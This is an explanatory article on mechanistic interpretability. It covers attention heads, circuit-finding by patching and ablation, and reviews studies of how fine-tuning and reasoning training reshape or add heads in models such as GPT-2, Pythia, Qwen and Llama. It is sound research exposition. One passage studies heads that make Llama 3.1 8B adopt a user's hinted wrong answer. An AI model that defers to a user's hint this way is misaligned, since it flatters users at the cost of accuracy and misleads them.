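# How fine-tuning forms specialised attention heads, and why learned mechanisms appear suddenly

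## Attention heads, circuits and fine-tuning: the background

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which stack many near-identical layers, each with several units called attention heads. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text to produce a base model. They then fine-tune it, usually on far less data, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or reasons at length.

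Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. Researchers have found that after fine-tuning, some attention heads matter for tasks on which they seemed inactive before, while much of the existing mechanism remains. They have also found that such parts often form within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which performance barely changes. Whether the heads are really new and why they form so quickly are separate questions, and both depend on some details of how a transformer works.

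### From tokens to predictions

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every later component adds its output to each token's vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its own result. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), reads the sum and adds another. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

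$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and then run the rest of the computation. Most experiments on heads rely on this.

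MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention heads move information between tokens. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count a combined total of 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

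### The two jobs of an attention head

A head first computes where to read. It forms a query vector, $W_Q h_i$, for the token at position $i$, and a key vector, $W_K h_j$, for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns these scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one.

Then it computes what to copy. Each position also has a value vector, $W_V h_j$. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and an output matrix writes the result into the stream at position $i$:

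$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V h_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's two jobs, choosing where to read and what to copy, are separable. To study copying alone, researchers can record every attention pattern in one run of a model and hold the patterns fixed in a second run. The separation also limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its effect on the next word depends only on the token it read, "keep". Fine-tuning can therefore change where a head reads without changing what it copies, or the reverse, and a test of only one will miss a change in the other.

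### A worked example: the induction head

If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next token. An induction head is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction. Given A B … A, it finds the earlier A and copies B, the token that followed it.

A single head cannot do this alone. At the second A, the head must attend to B, which it has to identify by the A just before it. But a head computes each key from the residual stream at that key's own position, and at the start of the model the stream at B contains only B and perhaps its position, so the key has no information about the preceding token.

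The solution takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the token just before and copies information about it forward. The stream at B now carries "B, preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its keys from the "preceded by" part. At the second A its query encodes A, which matches the key at B, so most of its attention goes to B.
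3. Its value and output matrices then copy B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The rule works whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested whether the mechanism needs two parts by altering the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key is a trainable blend of the key at its own position and the one before, so the architecture itself supplies the previous-token step. Ordinary one-layer transformers gain little from a long context, but those with smeared keys learned to predict much better late in a text than early in it. Smeared keys also led deeper models to acquire this ability sooner.

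A head can do several things, though, and whether it counts as a given type depends on the threshold chosen. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, with separate scores for attending to the right place and for copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that also helps to translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 on the first and only 0.20 on the second.

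### Circuits, patching and ablation

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a given task. To look for circuits, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output.

The search starts from pairs of inputs. In one of the tasks that Li and Subramani use, a clean input is "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the right next word is "Frodo". The corrupted input swaps the names' roles, so the right answer changes. Activation patching runs the model on the clean input but replaces a single component's output with its value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Frodo" falls, that component carried information needed for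 the task. One can also patch outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run to find which components restore the right answer. The replacement output can even come from a different model, which is how one compares a base model with its fine-tuned version.

Patching every edge separately takes a lot of compute, so most large studies estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score, which estimates every edge's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass. A refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for a component that matters. The researcher then keeps the edges or components with the largest estimated effects and tests whether this circuit is sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient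 if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is disabled, and necessary if the behaviour suffers when the circuit itself is disabled.

The circuit that researchers find depends strongly on their method and cut-off. When Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components, two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. They studied short tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

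Ablation means disabling a component, and three kinds are common. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, replaces it with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary value for a head that rarely outputs it, and that inserting it can push the model well outside its normal range of activations. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the inputs and remove only what varies, so general processing such as grammar can stay intact. In practice, the choice of method sometimes makes little difference. Across pairs of tasks, Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation of whole component circuits. No kind of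 ablation gives a clean measure of a head's normal contribution, because later components can make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

### Ways of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs and outputs, raising the probability of each token of the given answer. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, produces those outputs for the model being trained, the student. In some versions the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. When the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, distillation is a form of SFT. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) therefore uses SFT on written-out reasoning to approximate distillation.

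Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, which discourages the model from drifting too far from that copy.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it samples itself. Something scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. With verifiable rewards, the scorer is a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get reward 1, wrong ones get 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25,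 so the right answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the rewards provide no signal. This is one reason to suspect that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities the model already shows occasionally.

Developers often chain these stages. Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its developers released checkpoints between the stages, so outsiders can see what each stage changed.

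Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit the update and can be combined with any of these objectives. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a correction to each chosen matrix. This correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

### What "new" can mean

Fine-tuning could in principle change a head's weights so that it does a different job. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later in pretraining, some induction heads turn into heads that carry a compressed representation of the task a prompt's examples illustrate.

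A head may also gain influence while performing the same function. Its output may grow, earlier layers may feed it different inputs, or later layers may respond to it more strongly. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives an example that involves no training. It studies heads that pull a model towards a wrong answer when the user hints at it ("I think the answer is B"). In chat format, the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave the hinted answer on 22% of a set of test questions, and on 69% when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question. On a larger set of questions, patching six of the heads undid about half of the switches that the added turns caused. Someone who compared only the two behaviours might have concluded that the model had acquired a new mechanism, although its weights were identical in both cases.

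The apparent change may also come mostly from how it is measured. Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it appears in the fine-tuned model's circuit for a task but not in the base model's, and they build each circuit by keeping a fixed number of top-scoring edges. A head just below the cut-off before fine-tuning and just above it afterwards would count as emergent, even if its role had barely changed. Barez and colleagues warn of a related error in methods that compare learned features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts. Fine-tuning can rotate such a direction, and these methods then count the old feature as new. They advise treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis, and the same caution applies to emergent heads.

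### What "sudden" can mean

A capability can appear to jump as training steps accumulate, as the amount of training data grows, or as models get larger. A jump over steps happens within one network, and researchers can follow it through checkpoints, the saved copies of the network's weights. A jump over model size appears when researchers compare separate networks at the end of training, and each of those networks might have learned smoothly. Steps and data are easy to confuse because they increase together when every batch contains new examples. Steps increase without new data only when training goes over a fixed dataset many times.

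Some jumps come from the measure. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability 0.8, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady progress on each token looks like a leap in exact-match accuracy. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported leaps, but note that sharp changes also turn up in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples within a single run. (The loss is the prediction error that training reduces.)

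*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes abrupt learning as a long plateau in performance followed by a sudden, sharp improvement. In its main experiment, a transformer with one layer and one head learns to add neighbouring numbers in a list, training on 256 fresh sequences at each step. Because there is no fixed training set to memorise, training and test loss are nearly identical, and both plateau before they fall.

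*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) defines grokking as generalisation that arrives late, after the model has already reached high accuracy on its training data. In the standard example, a small network learns arithmetic with remainders from a fixed set of sums. It soon gets the training sums right while performing near chance on unseen ones, and its test accuracy rises sharply only much later. In abrupt learning, by contrast, the model fails to fit even the training data during the long wait, so an explanation of one phenomenon may not apply to the other. Grokking experiments also differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, number of passes over the data and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown their quantitative results to transfer directly.

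## Circuits mapped before and after fine-tuning

One way to look for new heads is to map the circuit for a task in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, then compare the two. A head that appears only in the fine-tuned model's circuit may have formed during training. The strength of this evidence depends on the rule used to decide which heads belong to a circuit.

### How a head gets into a circuit

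Most of the comparisons below use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the version that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{input}_v} \right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

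Here $x$ is the clean input and $x'$ the corrupted one, each written as a sequence of token vectors. The component $u$ adds $z_u$ to the residual stream on the clean input and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those it gives on the clean input, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its gradient is the rate at which $\mathcal{L}$ changes as $v$'s input moves in each direction, averaged over $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. An edge gets a high score only if $u$'s output differs between the two inputs and the model's output is sensitive to that difference where it enters $v$.

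The gradient at a single point can miss a component's effect. Suppose the model's score on a task rises one-for-one with a component's output until that output reaches 1, then stays flat. The component outputs 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so replacing the clean output with the corrupted one lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at the clean point is zero, so an estimate from that point alone would also be zero. With $m = 5$, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4 and the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

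Researchers rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, but must choose how many to keep. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep 5% of all edges. Park and colleagues keep the top 5,000, then simplify the result with a cut-off of 0.1. A head belongs to the circuit if at least one of its edges is kept.

Wang and colleagues measure how sufficient a circuit is by its faithfulness, which they define as $1 - |F(M) - F(C)| / F(M)$, where $F(M)$ is the performance of the whole model and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone. Because faithfulness is measured against the model's performance rather than the correct answers, a circuit can be highly faithful to a model that gets most answers wrong.

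### Arithmetic: the heads stay and the connections change

Wang and colleagues object that earlier work, including a study of entity tracking (following which object is where in a text), fine-tuned models on tasks they could already do. Fine-tuning has little to add in such cases, so the old circuit would be expected to remain intact. They instead chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their models did badly. Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, got 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 right, and 16% of number sequences. Fine-tuning all its weights raised these to 79% and 92%. The researchers kept a fifth of the problems out of training and used them to measure accuracy and find the circuits.

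The researchers saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, mapped a circuit at each one, and computed a change rate, which is the number of nodes or edges that differ between consecutive checkpoints as a share of the original circuit, averaged over the run. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Added nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers, added and deleted edges were mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than nodes when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, and in two larger models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. In every case the changes shrank as accuracy rose.

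On this account, fine-tuning mostly rewires components that were already in use. That is plausible, but part of the gap between edge and node change rates comes from how change is measured. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and three are replaced by three others, 30% of its edges have changed but the head is still in the circuit. It would leave only if it lost all its edges. Edges should therefore turn over faster than nodes even if training did nothing systematic. The rate also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and comes back, so it measures turnover rather than the net difference between the first and last circuits.

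Wang and colleagues came close to measuring how much the circuit changes when the model stays fixed and only the problems vary. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by turning 7 + 12 into 7 + 15, rebuilt the circuit, and measured the share of edges that the old and new circuits had in common. The two circuits overlapped much more in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised network. So the pretrained model has a stable circuit for arithmetic even though it gets most of the sums wrong. However, the change rate is not corrected for the variation that the altered problems caused.

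Better evidence that the changed edges matter comes from using them to guide training. The researchers found the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned from scratch with rank-32 low-rank adapters on those layers and rank-8 adapters on the others. As a control, they gave the rank-32 adapters to five random layers instead. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 1.4B in per cent, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

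| Task | Before training | Same rank (16) in every layer | Extra rank in random layers | Extra rank in the most changed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

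The chosen layers beat the random ones on every task, by ten points on sequences and by half a point on multiplication. On most tasks the chosen layers also trained at a higher learning rate than the rest, which makes the comparison with ordinary adapters less clear. The method also needs a finished fine-tuning run to find the layers, so it saves parameters but doesn't reduce the work. Still, if the edge changes were pure noise, the layers chosen from them should do no better than random ones.

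Wang and colleagues also tried two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the pretrained model solved under 1%. They merged the addition and multiplication circuits and compared the result with the two-step circuit. The merged and two-step circuits shared 69 of their top 100 edges. However, the addition and multiplication circuits already shared 51 with each other, so the merged circuit explains only somewhat more than a general arithmetic circuit would.

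### GPT-2 small: stronger heads and extra copies

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied the opposite case, a task the model could already do. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", it should answer "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had traced how it does this. Some heads detect that Mark occurs twice, and inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to Mark. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while negative name movers make that name a less likely output. Backup name movers do the copying if someone ablates the main ones.

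Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,360 sentences of this kind for up to 100 passes and traced the circuit again at several points. They did most of the tracing by hand, patching one path between heads at a time, and used automatic edge scores only for a second task, in which the model must pick a year later than a given one. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 6.32 after one pass and 26.83 after a hundred.

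To see where the improvement came from, the researchers ran the original circuit's heads alone inside the fine-tuned model and compared the result with the newly traced circuit. After three passes the new circuit scored 11.50, and the added heads accounted for 2.2 of that. After a hundred passes it scored 26.65, and the added heads accounted for 0.41. The circuit grew from 1.9% to 2.7% of the model, but each added head repeated a job that another head already did. Nearly all of the improvement came from the old heads doing the same jobs more strongly, which the researchers call amplification. One name mover, for example, attended much less to Mark after fine-tuning and so copied Rebecca more selectively. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they work against the right answer.

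One head that could look new in normal use, head 10 of layer 10, already had its ability before fine-tuning. In the original model it was a backup name mover, which contributed little in normal use and showed its ability only when other heads were disabled. After three passes it behaved like a main name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

The researchers then tried to break the circuit by training on wrong answers. When the answer was always Mark, the logit difference fell to −11.06 within five passes. The name movers now copied Mark, and the negative name movers switched to suppressing Mark. When the answer was a random name from outside the sentence, the inhibition heads began suppressing both names and the name movers stopped copying Rebecca. In both cases, almost all the damage was in heads that already belonged to the circuit. A third corrupted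 dataset, in which a random name replaced the second "Mark", had no noticeable effect.

Retraining on correct sentences restored the circuit after a few passes. Mostly the same heads performed the same functions as before, and the name movers ended up stronger than they were before the corruption. The obvious explanation is that the bad training shifted the weights without erasing the underlying structure. The model may instead have relearned the task in these heads because they are the easiest place to learn it, given what the earlier layers supply.

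The results fit the objection about easy tasks. Wang and colleagues put GPT-2's accuracy on this task at around 98% before any fine-tuning, so training could strengthen a working circuit and did not need to build another. The results are still informative about how existing mechanisms change, but they leave open what happens when a model has to learn something it could not do before.

### Reasoning training in Qwen and Llama

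Learning to write long solutions to competition problems is a bigger change of behaviour, and this is where Park and colleagues report emergent heads. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small maths model from Alibaba that had already been instruction-tuned, so "base" here only means "before reasoning training". They compared it with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. They also trained the same starting model with SFT on a large set of worked maths solutions, and with GRPO on the same set and on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

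On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the starting model's circuit contained 56 heads. The distilled model's circuit had 32 heads that the original lacked, the SFT model's had 34, and the two GRPO models' had 19 and 20. After distillation, about two-thirds of the original heads and every MLP block remained in the circuit. Park and colleagues take this to mean that distillation extends the original circuit rather than replacing it. However, about a third of the original heads dropped out, which is a sizeable number compared with the 32 added.

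Under SFT, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, the first checkpoint, and most of them stayed to the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, and the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward. Few were left at the end. The researchers describe this as a search that tries out heads and prunes the ones that do not help. They add that this would explain why models trained with reinforcement learning often stay within the limits of what the starting model could do.

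SFT used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the main GRPO run used 1 × 10⁻⁶, forty times lower, so GRPO's smaller set of heads may be partly due to its weights changing less. Park and colleagues also show a GRPO run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but do not discuss what it changed.

The location of the heads depended on the model. In Qwen, the SFT heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, heads again accumulated under SFT, but in the early and middle layers. Under GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared in Llama as they had in Qwen, but after step 500 many more became active across the early and middle layers, making the pattern look more like SFT. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama starts out weaker at maths and needs broader changes. They describe this as a correlation, and a comparison of one model of each kind is unlikely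 to establish more.

Two heads, head 8 of layer 0 and head 1 of layer 5, emerged under SFT and in both GRPO runs. Three runs with different objectives would be unlikely to build the same heads from scratch. More likely, the heads were already close to useful in the starting model, or they respond to something that all three runs add to the text, such as the opening words of a reasoning trace.

### What the ablations support

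Park and colleagues tested the emergent heads by setting the outputs of five to ten of them to zero and running the model on benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the starting model's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. These are the distilled models' scores, in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier maths competition.

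| Model and heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, starting model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, starting model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
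| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues highlight the drop on AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 26.6. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from nine right answers to eight. The standard error of a score of 30% on 30 problems is about 8 points, so a drop of 3.4 points is indistinguishable from chance. The drop on AIME 2025, from eight problems to five, is larger but could still be due to chance. On GPQA and AMC, removing the starting model's heads did more damage than removing the emergent ones. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 12 problems to 16. Park and colleagues accept that some emergent heads may not help reasoning or may even interfere with it. The 7B results are equally consistent with the test having too little statistical power to measure the effect of removing a handful of heads.

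Another problem is that we can't conclude a head is specifically for reasoning just because scores collapse without it. Setting the trivia heads to zero reduced the 1.5B model's score to zero on every benchmark, including the maths ones, presumably because those heads do something that all text generation needs. The same explanation could apply to the heads that emerged under SFT, since removing about ten of them brought every benchmark score close to zero. Small drops are also hard to interpret, because self-repair can hide part of what a head contributes.

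Park and colleagues also ablated the reasoning heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model before reasoning training, where by their definition these heads are not part of the circuit. The AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 9.0 and the AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6. These differences are small too, and zeroing any head does some general damage. But if the 3.4-point fall in the distilled model is evidence that the heads matter there, the 4.3-point fall in the starting model is evidence that they mattered before reasoning training.

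Amplifying the heads did not give clearer results. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the SFT heads by 1.3 in the starting model, its score on MATH, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 56.0 to 58.2, but its AMC score fell from 38.5 to 37.3 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to zero. They interpret this as a trade-off between benchmarks, which matches what they saw in the trained models. On one AIME problem, for example, the starting model found the right answer, 540, by writing a short program. After SFT, the model reached 540 by algebra, but then rechecked its work and gave a wrong answer.

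The heads from the GSM8K run, taken at step 100, fit the trade-off less well. Multiplying their outputs by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0 to 60.2 and cut AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3. Halving their outputs raised MATH to 63.0 and also cut AIME 2024 to 3.3. If the heads helped with one kind of problem and hurt with another, strengthening and weakening them should move each score in opposite directions. That happened only on AMC, which fell from 38.5 to 30.1 when the heads were strengthened and rose to 42.1 when they were weakened. On MATH and AIME 2024, both changes moved the score the same way, which looks more like the effect of disturbing the model than a measure of what these heads do.

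Park and colleagues also tried the gentler mean ablation in a pilot on AMC, first on five reasoning heads and then on five of the starting model's heads. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They kept zero ablation for the main experiments, arguing that reasoning problems vary too much in length and content for an average to be meaningful, and that mean ablation barely separated the groups of heads. Their argument about averages is reasonable, but one would also expect similar scores if the two groups were alike. They treat their ablation scores only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is removed entirely.

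### Thinking switched on and off

Some models let the user turn extended reasoning, or thinking, on or off. Park and colleagues mapped circuits in one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, under both settings and found no set of heads specific to thinking. The two circuits largely overlapped, and the one with thinking off contained many more heads. They interpret this to mean that the model has learned an efficient route for reasoning and, when it cannot use that route, falls back on a larger and more redundant set of heads.

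The model scored much worse with thinking off, 30.0 against 80.0 on AIME 2024. Setting some of the extra heads to zero raised that score to 36.6 and the AIME 2025 score from 13.3 to 20.0, two more problems solved in each case, but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per problem, the unmodified model kept a slight advantage. The ablated model was ahead only when given one or two attempts. The researchers suggest that the extra heads add noise to any single answer but let the model explore more varied solutions. With only 30 problems, this remains a hypothesis to test.

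### Prompts that differ in style

Edge scores depend on the contrast between the clean and the corrupted input. The two inputs differ in one fact in the names task, and in an operator or a number in the arithmetic tasks. Park and colleagues instead varied the opening of the answer. For the starting model, the clean text is a problem followed by the opening of that model's own answer, such as "We'll use Python to help us", and the corrupted text has the reasoning model's opening. For the reasoning model they swapped the two, so the answer in the clean text begins "Okay, so I have this problem".

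The circuits therefore contain the edges that respond to differences in how an answer opens. Some of that difference is probably about reasoning, since a model that begins with "Okay, so" is about to think aloud. But a head that only detects a chatty opening, or the marker that starts the thinking section, would also score highly. And because the clean text for each model is in that model's own style, the inputs change along with the weights. An unchanged head could appear in only the second circuit because the text is different.

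The same study provides some direct evidence for this. Park and colleagues mapped two circuits in the distilled 7B model on the same AIME problems, one with the model's normal opening and one with a sampled answer that lacked the explicit thinking marker. The second circuit was more complex and had more heads. The weights were identical, so the extra heads came from the prompt alone.

A cleaner design would run both models on the same text, or build the corrupted input by changing a number in the problem, as Wang and colleagues do. Park and colleagues did support their head-level results with a second method, which breaks the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into learned features. The results were broadly similar, with first-layer attention and the later layers mattering more after distillation. But the second method used the same type of prompts, so it cannot rule out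 the same explanation.

### Crossing the cut-off

Even with perfect prompts, what counts as "emergent" depends on a threshold. The table shows four heads before and after fine-tuning, assuming a threshold of 1.0 and a single edge per head. The relative change is the difference between the two scores divided by their sum, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

| Head | Score before | Score after | Result of the circuit comparison | Relative change |
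|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.05 | new | +0.05 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.95 | lost | −0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | absent from both | +0.64 |
| D | 1.10 | 5.00 | present in both | +0.64 |

Head A is emergent but has barely changed. Heads C and D have changed a great deal, but the comparison detects neither, so reporting only the new heads would wrongly identify A as the head that changed.

Park and colleagues check their lists by computing the relative change for every head, and the two agree. However, they add up only the scores of edges in a circuit. Head A's edge falls outside the first circuit, so its score before training counts as 0 and its relative change becomes 1.05 / 1.05 = 1, the highest possible value. The check therefore depends on the same threshold as the lists and would agree with them whether or not the heads had changed much. Park and colleagues note that the measure covers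 only shifts within the top-scoring circuits.

Keeping a fixed number of edges also causes a problem, because the cut-off score can move. If fine-tuning lowers the scores of many edges, the 5,000th-highest score might fall from 1.0 to 0.9. A head with a steady score of 0.95 would then enter the circuit without having changed.

Scores drifting across the threshold could also explain some of the heads that appear and disappear under GRPO. A head whose score moves between 0.95 and 1.05 from one checkpoint to the next looks just like a head that training activates, prunes and activates again. The link with the reward is some evidence against this explanation, since random drift should not follow the reward. But the reward also changes how the model writes, which might shift the scores of many heads at once. Rebuilding the circuit several times in an unchanged model, with fresh prompts each time,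 would show how many heads cross the threshold by chance, and a list of 19 emergent heads is hard to interpret without that number.

### Scoring heads directly

Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by giving every head a score and reporting how the scores are distributed. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason about images, which tend to drift away from the image over a long answer. It identifies moments when attention to the image jumps above its average over the previous 16 tokens. In three models, ten heads carried more than 40% of this signal, and setting those ten to zero reproduced most of the accuracy loss that came from blocking attention to the image. This doesn't show whether training created the group, which would require comparing the same heads' shares before and after training.

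Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mapped circuits before and after fine-tuning in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They also used Qwen3, whose thinking and no-think modes share all their weights and differ only in the prompt. In no-think mode, the prompt ends with an empty four-token thinking section, as if the model had already finished thinking. The researchers trained three sizes of the model in this mode with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its answers became nearly three times as long. Before this training, the same model scored 0.74 with thinking on.

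One hypothesis was that training mostly revived the thinking mode the model already had. This was tested by taking the difference between the model's internal activations in thinking and no-think mode on identical text, then measuring how far a change moves the model along that direction. A shift of 0 means no movement, and 1 means as far as the thinking mode. Training in no-think mode moved the largest model by 0.56.

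Only attention can carry information from the empty section to the answer, so the researchers looked for the heads that attend to it. In the original models, about 90% of heads put less than 1% of their attention on the section's four tokens, and only five to seven heads per model put 10% or more. When the researchers blocked that attention in the 5% of heads that attend to the section most, the original 8B model shifted by 0.78 towards thinking. Blocking it in the same number of random heads gave a shift of 0.03. A few heads were therefore already keeping the model in no-think mode before fine-tuning.

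Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original, running both models on the same tokens. In the 8B model, copying head 19 of layer 18 alone produced 44% of the shift that training had caused, and it did so again on 60 answers that the researchers had not used to pick the head. This head ranks in the top 0.2% for attention to the empty section. At every model size, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the section.

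This is a stronger design than a comparison of circuits. Both models read the same text, so style cannot account for the result, and each head's measured effect can be compared with that of random heads. The result also differs from Park and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning, since the heads that carried the change were already doing a related job in the original model. The shift in activations does not measure accuracy, and the effects of single heads are not additive. Another experiment, on the 8B model, did link the shift to accuracy. Resetting a small part of the trained model's activations, the part that best separates the two modes, to its original values removed 75% of the gain in accuracy.

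It is less clear how the result applies to reasoning training in general. Qwen3 already had a full thinking mode that four tokens could switch on, so reinforcement learning had a large existing capability to bring back. Qwen2.5-Math, the model in which Park and colleagues looked for emergent heads, has no such switch, and training may have had to build more of the capability itself.

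## Swapping parts between a base model and its fine-tuned version

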